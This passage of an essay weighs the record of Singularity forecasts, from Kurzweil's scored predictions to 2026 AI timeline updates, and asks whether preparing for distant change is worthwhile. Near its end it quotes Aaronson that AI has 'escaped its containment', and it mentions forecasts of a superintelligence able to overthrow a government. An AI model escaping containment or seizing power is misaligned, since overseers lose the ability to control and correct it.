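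Kurzweil has never changed his prediction that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by then a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. People who build AI now forecast similar dates. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. If AGI arrives then and causes an intelligence explosion, Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity will have been too late.

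### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true

Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about particular technologies, and people who have counted his successes disagree widely. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) quotes two of Kurzweil's own scores for his predictions about 2009: 102 correct out of 108, and 127 out of 147. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, explained that 12 of the 127 were "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two.

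Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, set out to score Ray Kurzweil's predictions independently. He first rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the 2009 forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

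In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 predictions about 2019. This time only 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false. Five predictions were rated false by every assessor who rated them, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing virtual touch. The two rated most accurate were that an underclass would remain a problem and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. Armstrong still suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done much worse.

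Dan Luu, a software engineer, gave Kurzweil the lowest score, with four of 59 predictions correct. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had cited as evidence of Kurzweil's accuracy, and counted a prediction as right only if every part of it was true as written and on time.

| Who did the scoring | Year predicted | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86%, or 78% without near misses |
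| Armstrong's first group | 2009 | 172 | 42% of ratings |
| Armstrong's second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% of ratings |
| Armstrong's 2020 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% of ratings |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Luu's list includes predictions from an earlier book and later ones about 2019, which every scorer rated lower, and it uses Wikipedia's summaries instead of Kurzweil's own sentences. Kurzweil's 86% is still very hard to defend, since neither group of Armstrong's volunteers gave his predictions for the same year a score above half that.

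Luu graded other people by the same strict rule. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read. The futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10%. The programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine modest predictions about his own industry, scored 50%. Kurzweil was therefore about average for a professional futurist and much worse than an expert making predictions about his own field.

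### How the scoring rules change the result

One of Kurzweil's disputed predictions for 2009 shows how much his score depends on the counting rules. He predicted that intelligent roads, which would guide driverless cars, would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil scores 50% if the two statements count separately, and 0% if they count as one prediction that has to be right in both parts.

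Neither rule is obviously correct. Under the first, Kurzweil gets as much credit for saying that local roads would stay ordinary as he would have got for foreseeing intelligent roads. Under the second, he gets no credit for seeing that change would be slower on local roads. Joining the two statements still seems fairer here, because the one about local roads mostly limits the one about intelligent roads.

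Counting related predictions as one can also raise a forecaster's score. Suppose he gets six predictions right and four wrong, and the four are wrong only because they share a mistaken assumption, for instance that everyone would wear computer displays in their glasses. If each prediction counts separately, he scores six out of ten, or 60%. If the four mistakes count as one, he scores six out of seven, or 86%. A critic and an admirer could therefore agree on every fact and still report very different scores.

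Graders have to use even more judgment when a prediction is vague. Armstrong's 2020 assessors disagreed most about the prediction that computation would be everywhere, so lacking a computer would be "rarely an issue" for students. Readers might call this true if they were thinking of Norway but false if they were thinking of Niger.

Safe predictions raise a forecaster's score without showing any skill. If he makes ten bold predictions and one comes true, he scores 10%. If he adds ten safe ones that all come true, he scores 55%, although he knows no more about the future. Luu found that most of Kurzweil's successes were safe predictions, such as his predictions that the world economy wouldn't collapse and that more deaf people would use cochlear implants.

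Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, but several of his readers asked what chance would be. Nobody can say, because there is no standard list of things that might have happened. A better test would be to ask ordinary people which predictions they agree with when a forecaster publishes them, then check years later whether the forecaster did better than they did. Nobody seems to have done this for the predictions Kurzweil published in 1999.

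Near misses matter most for a movement that cares about dates. One of Armstrong's readers defended Kurzweil's forecast that solar power would reach a tipping point around 2010, because solar power in Spain matched the price of grid electricity in 2012. An investor might accept a two-year error, but someone who expected to stop ageing by 2011 could not wait until 2029. The error a grader should allow therefore depends on how people would use the forecast.

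Readers have also looked for a regular pattern in Kurzweil's lateness. Perhaps everything he predicts happens ten years late, or takes twice as long as he expects. Under either rule, his 1999 predictions for 2009 should have come true in 2019. His 1999 predictions for 2029 would come true in 2039 under the first rule and in 2059 under the second. If AGI arrives by 2029, both rules will have failed for his most important prediction.

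### Mechanisms and general direction

The movement's predictions were least accurate about how AI would be built. Yudkowsky's plan for 2010 involved a new programming language called Flare and an open-source AI architecture that an industry would build on. Kurzweil expected researchers to scan the brain, work out its algorithms and copy them into machines. An AI industry now exists, but its progress has come mostly from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, with little help from brain scans.

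Kurzweil deserves some credit for neural networks. He predicted that they and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, would both be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because only the part about neural networks came true. A reader who returned to Armstrong's results in 2020 thought that most people in 1999 would have dismissed even that part. The reader also noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, where speech recognition and live translation had become good only in the previous few years.

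Kurzweil derived his 2029 date for human-level AI from the price of computing, which is about a hundred times higher than he projected. If AGI arrives by 2029 anyway, it will be partly because companies spent billions of dollars on computing, whereas he had imagined a machine costing $1,000. That would be weaker evidence for his law of accelerating returns than if AGI had arrived on time through the mechanism he described.

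The movement did well on general direction. Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all thought that machine intelligence would become one of the most important subjects in the world within their readers' lifetimes, and it has. This was a bolder prediction than faster computers. But they also expected great changes in medicine, virtual reality and nanotechnology, and most of those have come much more slowly.

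### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

A forecaster's score is more informative when compared with the scores of others who attempted the same task. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers famous for entertaining fiction because choosing people famous for correct predictions would have biased the sample towards correct predictions.

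Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and ignored their fiction. Its graders gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant everyone already knew it, and 5 meant no existing trend pointed to it. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and left out those Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses. By this count, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

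Karnofsky found Asimov's successful predictions impressive but thought many of Heinlein's were obvious, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel. He called the overall record "fine". He argued that the three writers had mostly been guessing, while people who forecast AI today weigh evidence and practise estimating probabilities. If casual guesses about the distant future can be right half the time, we should take careful forecasts of AI seriously.

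Luu replied that Karnofsky had rounded up at every step. He argued that near misses should count as misses rather than be left out of the total. If a writer has ten hits, ten misses and five near misses, Karnofsky's rule gives a success rate of 50% and Luu's gives 40%. Luu also objected that some of the successes were hardly predictions. Arb had given full marks to a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and to a statement that something "may well" happen.

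Luu also objected to Karnofsky's description of Kurzweil as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", which Karnofsky based on Armstrong's figures. In the 2020 exercise, 12% of all ratings were "true", but this is a share of votes, not predictions. When Luu averaged the votes on each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true, and 32 as false. Luu is right about the difference, but averaging is a demanding test, because a prediction that three-quarters of the assessors call true and the rest call false comes out as only "weakly true".

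Karnofsky and Luu disagree mainly about forecasts of AI. Karnofsky relied on a model that gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2055. Luu pointed out that the model's estimate for 2100 could range from 34% to 88% depending on how far the price of computing fell, and that nobody had good grounds for the figure it used. His criticism is sound, because adding probabilities to a guess doesn't make it better informed. But the model's forecast now looks too late, whereas Luu suspected Karnofsky of favouring evidence for early dates.

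Professional futurists have been overconfident too. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). They rated "pervasive business use of computers" among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

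Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates, which may mean only that they thought each innovation fairly likely. They also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds of up to five to one, a probability of 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they were more than 83% confident about the innovations on the first list, and so were hugely overconfident. Their expectations exceeded the actual results by about as much as Kurzweil's score for himself exceeded the one Armstrong's first volunteers gave him.

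### Newer forecasts have often been too slow

AI forecasters have recently done better over shorter periods. In 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the story's account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and finds 19 completely right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

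Kokotajlo guessed that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was close. He also expected chatbots to be losing momentum by then, which was badly wrong. The evaluation found him better on technical details than on society, and if anything too cautious about what AI could do. One person did the grading in about an hour, and Kokotajlo was looking only three years ahead, whereas Asimov looked 36 years ahead on average. Even so, this is a good result for a story he offered as only one way things might go.

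Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. He and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but thought it would more probably arrive later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%.

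Most other people made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, underestimated it the most, along with the general public, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Adding ten years to an enthusiast's forecast would have worked well for Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 but very badly for AI in 2025.

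### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its predicted dates earlier several times this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning an AI so capable that a company would do better with it and no human researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

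By November all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

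That is a reason to take the acceleration seriously but to treat the new date as tentative. METR's estimate covers one company and could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group moved its forecast by about a year in three months and may well have to move it again.

Other well-informed people disagree by more than a decade:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
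| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at almost everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg's figure, which Digg reported on 25 November, is provisional but unusually consistent with his past views. At the end of 2011, he already put the average date for human-level AI at 2028. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Like the AI Futures Project, he assumes that nobody slows down.

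Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on the same podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself using roughly the computers and data that companies already have. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this would soon produce superintelligence. Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies so much confidence. Both accept that even a 20% chance is enough that governments need a serious plan.

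The AI Futures Project forecasts superhuman AI within Vinge's window and a little before 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation falls after Vinge's window and about a decade after Kurzweil's date. It is still earlier than 2045, when Kurzweil predicted the Singularity, so one of today's more cautious forecasters expects full automation sooner than many people thought reasonable when *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

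Some of these forecasts will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

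## Whether long-run thinking is worthwhile when predictions fail

After so many missed dates, a reasonable person might stop thinking about the distant future and deal with problems as they arrive. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. Very large changes may come.
2. Preparing for them takes time.
3. A forecaster can be wrong about the date and right about the direction.
4. Ignoring the question amounts to forecasting that life will go on much as before.

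Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom all argued for the first premise, with different degrees of confidence. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) makes the case for starting long-term projects early. It replies to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that people who feared "evil AI" had mistaken advances in one aspect of AI for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. Even if such a machine was far away, a project that takes thirty years would have to begin thirty years before its results were needed.

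The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came to accept the last two premises after being wrong himself. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away, and thought he was only admitting ignorance. By December 2023, in *On being wrong about AI*, he saw that he had put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change. He concluded that "radical ignorance" is never an excuse for assuming that everything will stay basically the same. Aaronson (2026) added in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, although Yudkowsky's date of 2010 was badly wrong.

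These premises show that preparing could be worthwhile. Whether it is depends on what it costs and whether people prepare for the right thing.

### What preparation is worth

Suppose preparation costs 1 and saves 100 if the change comes and the preparation fits it. If p is the chance of the change and q the chance that the preparation fits, the expected gain is

100pq − 1

If the chance of change is 10%, the average gain from preparing is 10q − 1, where q is the chance that the preparation fits the change, so preparing is worthwhile if q is above 10%. The average gain is 1 when q is 20% and −0.5 when q is 5%.

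Being wrong about how a change will happen can matter more than being wrong about when. Suppose a preparation costs 1 unit and has a 40% chance of fitting the change, in which case it saves 10. If the change comes on time, the preparation's expected value after its cost is 3. If the change comes so late that people value the saving at only half as much, the expected value is still 1. But if they have misunderstood how the change will happen and the preparation cannot fit, they lose the full 1 unit, however accurate their date was.

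Whether a predicted date is too early or too late also matters. A flood wall finished ten years before the flood still works, but a half-built one may not. Expecting a change too early usually does less damage than expecting it too late, unless the preparations expire, as vaccine stocks do, or the early date panics people into harmful actions.

Misguided preparation can also make the change worse. When the preparation had a 20% chance of fitting, the expected gain was 1. If a preparation that doesn't fit adds damage D when the change comes, the expected gain falls to 1 − 0.08D, which is negative once D exceeds 12.5. So preparation that is likely to be wrong can lose on average even if the harm it risks is only slightly more than an eighth of the benefit it offers.

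### Preparing for more than one future

Preparing for several futures at once makes a plan more likely to fit what happens. Herman Kahn developed this method, scenario planning, for the American military, and a group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it in the late 1960s. As Rejeski and Olson describe in *Has Futurism Failed?*, Shell's planners considered that supplies from the Middle East might fail, and the company found other sources before the oil embargo of 1973, without having to predict it. This is only one success, and one that supporters of the method like to retell, but it shows that a plan can work without predicting when an event will happen.

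Writers on AI also use scenarios. According to Penguin Random House, Murray Shanahan's introduction to the singularity investigates a range of them without trying to predict which will happen. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case with GDP 32% higher by 2030, far beyond what most economists expect.

Vinge applied the method to his own most famous forecast, the Singularity, in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He pointed out that nobody could plan for what followed the Singularity, so plans for more than fifty years ahead would be useful mainly if his forecast was wrong.

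He thought the Singularity might plausibly not happen because nobody would work out how to write the software, and he listed signs to look for. Large software projects would fail so badly that their owners abandoned them. Buyers would then stop wanting faster computers they couldn't use, and manufacturers would stop improving chips long before they reached any physical limit. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined ageing enthusiasts in care homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

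So far the opposite has happened. Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code, according to co-founder Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*. Vinge's list is still valuable because he said in advance what would count against him.

He then described three long futures without a Singularity:

- **A Return to MADness.** Countries return to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and environmental stress makes it more dangerous.
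- **The Golden Age.** Population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters bring civilisation down again and again, and each time it recovers, unless one of them kills everyone.

Vinge found the third much more plausible than the second. He recommended research into longer lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about that time. Above all, he wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, which would protect humanity against a disaster on one planet. They would also give humanity many histories to learn from instead of one, just as researchers can find out which diets are dangerous by following thousands of people rather than a single person.

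Vinge expected space settlements to matter with or without a Singularity, so they suit several possible futures. But he wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold first, and he conceded that cheap access to space comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction. Even such a widely useful preparation can add to the danger in the short run.

### What early thinking about the Singularity achieved

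The movement's own preparations are a test of the argument. By 2001, Yudkowsky was working on how to make AI safe, when almost nobody else was. The field has since attracted people with other careers open to them, including Paul Christiano, who left quantum computing theory for it, and Aaronson, who spent two years on safety at OpenAI.

Politicians eventually listened too. Fisher and Severini recount that in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a warning of human extinction signed by many leading researchers. Less than two weeks later, the head of the United Nations cited the scientists' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. The Singularitarians deserve only part of the credit, since the release of ChatGPT had alarmed many people who had never heard of them. But those people picked up arguments that the Singularitarians had spent two decades developing.

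The early technical work fitted later AI systems much less well, because Yudkowsky had expected designers to build an AI's goals deliberately, not to train large neural networks. MIRI decided that its technical research had largely failed. Some general ideas lasted better, such as the warning that a more intelligent machine will not automatically be kinder. Yudkowsky's error about the date even helped, because AI came later than he had planned for and people had time to start again.

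Yudkowsky had hurried to build superintelligence because of another prediction with a wrong date, this one about a war fought with nanotechnology. His institute never got close, so the direct damage was small. The indirect damage may be larger, because the movement got founders and investors interested in AGI, and its talk of inevitability gave competitors a reason to race.

The movement's overall effect depends on how much it sped up AGI and how much it sped up safety research, and nobody has a good estimate of either. If it brought AGI forward by two years and useful safety research forward by ten, people gained eight years of preparation, but if the figures were five and three, they lost two years.

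### Boden and the questions already at hand

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought talk of the Singularity distracted from what people could know. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (Oxford University Press, 2016), she called the idea "nonsense" because researchers were nowhere near simulating general human intelligence. She accepted that AI could equal humans in principle, but thought it probably wouldn't in practice because the project was too difficult and expensive.

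Boden thought AI could do harm. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), she explained that someone would have to decide whether the manufacturer, the programmers, the seller or the owner is responsible when a driverless car kills a child. She also asked what would restrain a small group with AI weapons, and who would pay for a basic income if AI companies avoided their taxes. Courts and parliaments can work on such questions now and correct their answers when they see the results, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on a plan for superintelligence.

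This is a good reason to focus mostly on nearer problems, but not to ignore distant ones. Boden's preference for a short horizon also relied on a long-range forecast. She thought human-level AI would need a complete theory of human psychology, and said in 2018 that programs "don't understand language at all". AI has since solved open problems in mathematics without any such theory. Her nearer questions also require thinking further ahead, because a government can't design a basic income without some idea of how many people will need it.

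### Acemoglu's ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has a more exact case for a short horizon. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would add in ten years to total factor productivity, which is roughly the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. He multiplied three numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do, measured by wages.
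- Companies could profitably use AI for about 23% of that work.
- Where they did, their costs would fall by about 14.4%.

The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is about 0.0066, or 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the early studies had measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. This estimate has an advantage over a curve that begins with the Big Bang, because anyone who disagrees can point to the number they think is wrong.

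Limiting the estimate to ten years still leaves the long-run question open. Acemoglu left out AI transforming science because he thought advances on that scale were unlikely within the decade. Singularitarians expect the largest gains to come from such advances, so his estimate assumes that they are wrong about the next ten years. The result also depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. If companies could profitably use AI for half of all work and halve the cost of that work, the same multiplication would give 25%.

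Acemoglu partly agrees. In June 2026 he still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% and doubted that AGI was close. But he also said that really large gains from automation would need something close to AGI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). AGI is therefore relevant to productivity forecasts. By August he was praising AI's mathematics, saying "it's really great, the way proofs are being done" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). New proofs don't yet show up in national output, so it is too early to say that his estimate has failed.

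He also told Lichtenberg that he was very worried about what would happen "if we don't change things now". He wants companies to redirect AI towards tools that make workers more capable. So he accepts that preparation takes time, and differs from the Singularitarians mainly over what to prepare for. In October he asked whether the problem was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he says that the right policies depend on the answer, which again raises the question of fit.

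### Aaronson's easier questions

Aaronson's (2008) objection in *The Singularity Is Far* was about how to do research. People in his field can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. For a question such as how to build human-level AI, he advised looking for an easier one that researchers would probably have to answer first anyway. If pressed, he would have guessed that human-level AI needed many more centuries or millennia of work.

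He gave four more reasons for not spending his own life on the Singularity. The further away a goal is, the more likely people are to find that it was the wrong one. A few people were already saying what was worth saying, so he could do more good elsewhere. The Doomsday Argument, a statistical argument that humanity may be nearer its end than its beginning, made him doubt that billions of glorious years lay ahead. And his own work in AI had shown him that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go.

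His advice about easier questions can be good even for someone who takes the Singularity seriously. Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of effort and brings a benefit of 100 units if the change comes and the preparation suits it. Preparing now has a 5% chance of suiting the change, and ten years of work on easier questions would raise this to 30%. If the total chance of the change is 10%, and only a tenth of that falls in the first ten years, waiting is worth 100 × 0.09 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.7, while preparing now is worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5. But if most of the chance falls in those ten years, the change, if it comes, will probably come before anyone who waits has prepared.

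So the advice depends on the date, and Yudkowsky challenged it on that point in a comment under the essay. He wrote that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. When heavier-than-air flight was five years off, he wrote, it still looked fifty years off or impossible. Another reader argued for a division of labour, because humanity could not put off dealing with advanced technology until it had solved its ordinary problems. Aaronson had already accepted much of this, since he saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject.

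Researchers also didn't answer the easier questions first. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that they still didn't understand why deep learning, the method behind today's AI, works so well. Engineers had made it work before theorists could explain it. One of his readers thought Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. That is about fair, since Yudkowsky hadn't expected larger neural networks to be enough either.

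Aaronson's outlook has changed sharply. In September 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that AI probably couldn't write a whole research paper in his field but could help him when he was stuck. A year later he wrote that the Singularity "has already started", though very unevenly, and that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He recalled that in 2006 even sceptics would have said the time to panic was when AI escaped its containment and solved famous mathematical problems. He said both had now happened, and he thought honest sceptics should keep to that test.

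### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The formula 100pq − 1 is dangerous because a large enough benefit makes preparation look worthwhile, however small the chance of success. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives is worth 10,000 lives on average, and anyone seeking more money can justify it by imagining that more lives are at stake. In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an event that has never happened, and the preparation may be just as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it.

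This objection defeats arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but the current case for preparing for AI doesn't rely on them. Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Aaronson once put the chance of a classic AI catastrophe at about 2%, compared with 10% to 95% among people who expect doom. Even a 2% chance is enough to justify preparing, just as a family would insure its house against a 2% chance of losing it.

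Still, nobody should rely heavily on the exact figure. Aaronson joked that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which everyone else would (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022). The ordinary average of those numbers is 25%. Because the choice of average changes the answer more than tenfold, the best preparations are those that make sense at either figure.

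### Beliefs that survive every failure

One objection is that if a missed date never counts against the predicted direction of change, nothing can prove believers wrong, and they can keep placing the Singularity twenty years ahead forever. The objection is correct about anyone who responds to every missed date by moving it later and staying just as confident.

A missed date should lower a forecaster's confidence in the direction she predicted, and lower it more the surer she was of the date. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI will ever come, and a 30% chance that, if it does, it will come by 2030. If 2030 passes without it, her confidence that it will ever come should fall to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. Had the second probability been 90%, her confidence should fall to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

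Sceptics can protect their beliefs in the same way. Aaronson complains of people who say AI will never do something, then say it doesn't count once AI has done it. Both sides can avoid this by writing down what would change their minds, as Vinge did with his signs of failure. In *Existential Reality*, Treder (2010) urged fellow transhumanists to admit that their proposals were tentative, partly so that others would take their plans more seriously.

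### Universities and the people building AI

Academic criticism might have corrected some of these mistakes earlier. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the movement's odd vocabulary and lack of rigour. Historians and social scientists were well placed to study long-run technological change, but they often dismissed such questions, especially when people in the technology industry raised them, so the debate went on without academic review. Fisher and Severini want philosophers of history, political theorists and others to join it now, because much of the disagreement is about how history works.

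The criticism is fair to most academics, though Bostrom did much of his work at Oxford. But academic attention would not have guaranteed better forecasts. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented under Aaronson's 2023 essay that in 2010 the theory suggested such progress would be impossible in the foreseeable future. Historians could have tested Kurzweil's milestones, but they probably would not have foreseen neural networks either.

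Most academics avoided long-run thinking, and people who build AI did much of it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 that people must "explore the future, or retreat from the present". He argued that those who deny what AI can do will have to react in a hurry later, as governments did when they acted too late against COVID. His example illustrates the fourth premise, since assuming in early 2020 that life would stay normal was itself a bad forecast.

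Clark also gave dates, which makes his view easier to test than a general warning. He expects AI to be able to design its own successors without help by December 2028. Some of his other predictions are much harder to check. For example, he expects humans and AI to make a discovery in April 2027 that will later win a Nobel Prize, but the committee may take decades to award it.

Clark's choice between exploration and denial leaves out MIRI's leaders, who take AI's future as seriously as he does but want to stop its development. His company also profits if people choose to explore. But he said that slowing down would probably be good if the whole world could do it together, and that competition between companies and countries currently prevents this. Such an agreement could take years to negotiate, so governments that want the option have to start work before they know whether they will need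 it.

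## The charges of religion and of political ideology

The people who think most about AI's distant future often also build or fund AI, so critics have scrutinized their motives. Some call Singularitarianism a religion, and others call it the political ideology of a rich minority. Each charge combines several claims, and only some of them bear on whether a Singularity will happen.

The religious charge contains four:

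1. The story of the Singularity resembles an apocalypse.
2. The idea descends from religious thought.
3. It appeals to people who are afraid to die.
4. Its believers rely on faith instead of evidence.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone terrified of death could still have excellent evidence that doctors will soon cure ageing. A person can also expect the Singularity purely on faith without fearing death.

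### The shape of the story

Critics' favourite joke about the Singularity is to call it "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase from the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998). Many evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Jesus will lift the faithful up to heaven.

In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, another novelist, Cory Doctorow (2007), tried to explain why the joke works. In his account, people who think the world is getting steadily worse eventually expect it to reach its lowest point in a religious apocalypse, while people who think it is getting steadily better eventually run out of improvements to imagine and place the Singularity at that limit.

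Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail. Robert Geraci holds that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec take the structure of their writing from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation (Geraci and Robinson). In both kinds of writing, a perfect world replaces a flawed one and believers receive better bodies. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil to Hal Lindsey, whose best-selling books told American Christians in the 1970s that the end was near. But Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and technology, found that hopes of a digital afterlife conflict with most Christian promises.

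The most recent version comes from Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages and finds all six in the story of AI. The last column below applies the same stages to the ozone layer:

| Stage | Thelot's AI story | The ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Spray cans and refrigerators release CFC gases |
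| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | In 1974 two chemists warn that CFCs destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is in turmoil | In 1985 scientists report a hole over Antarctica |
| Existential risk | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity | Ultraviolet light could harm life everywhere |
| Intervention | A few researchers make AI safe | Governments agree in 1987 to cut CFCs |
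| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | The ozone layer slowly recovers |

The ozone story has a less grand ending, but it fits the stages, and the chemists were right. Thelot concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, because any warning of a serious danger that people might avert will look much the same.

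The resemblance to religion would count against the belief if it put the Singularity in a class of predictions that almost always fail. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date because a sacred text or a vision revealed it. It is weaker evidence about forecasts based on measurements, which have a mixed record. Also, any predictions of human extinction on the list must be failures, since nobody would survive to record a success. That doesn't apply to predictions of paradise, because people would have noticed if one had come true.

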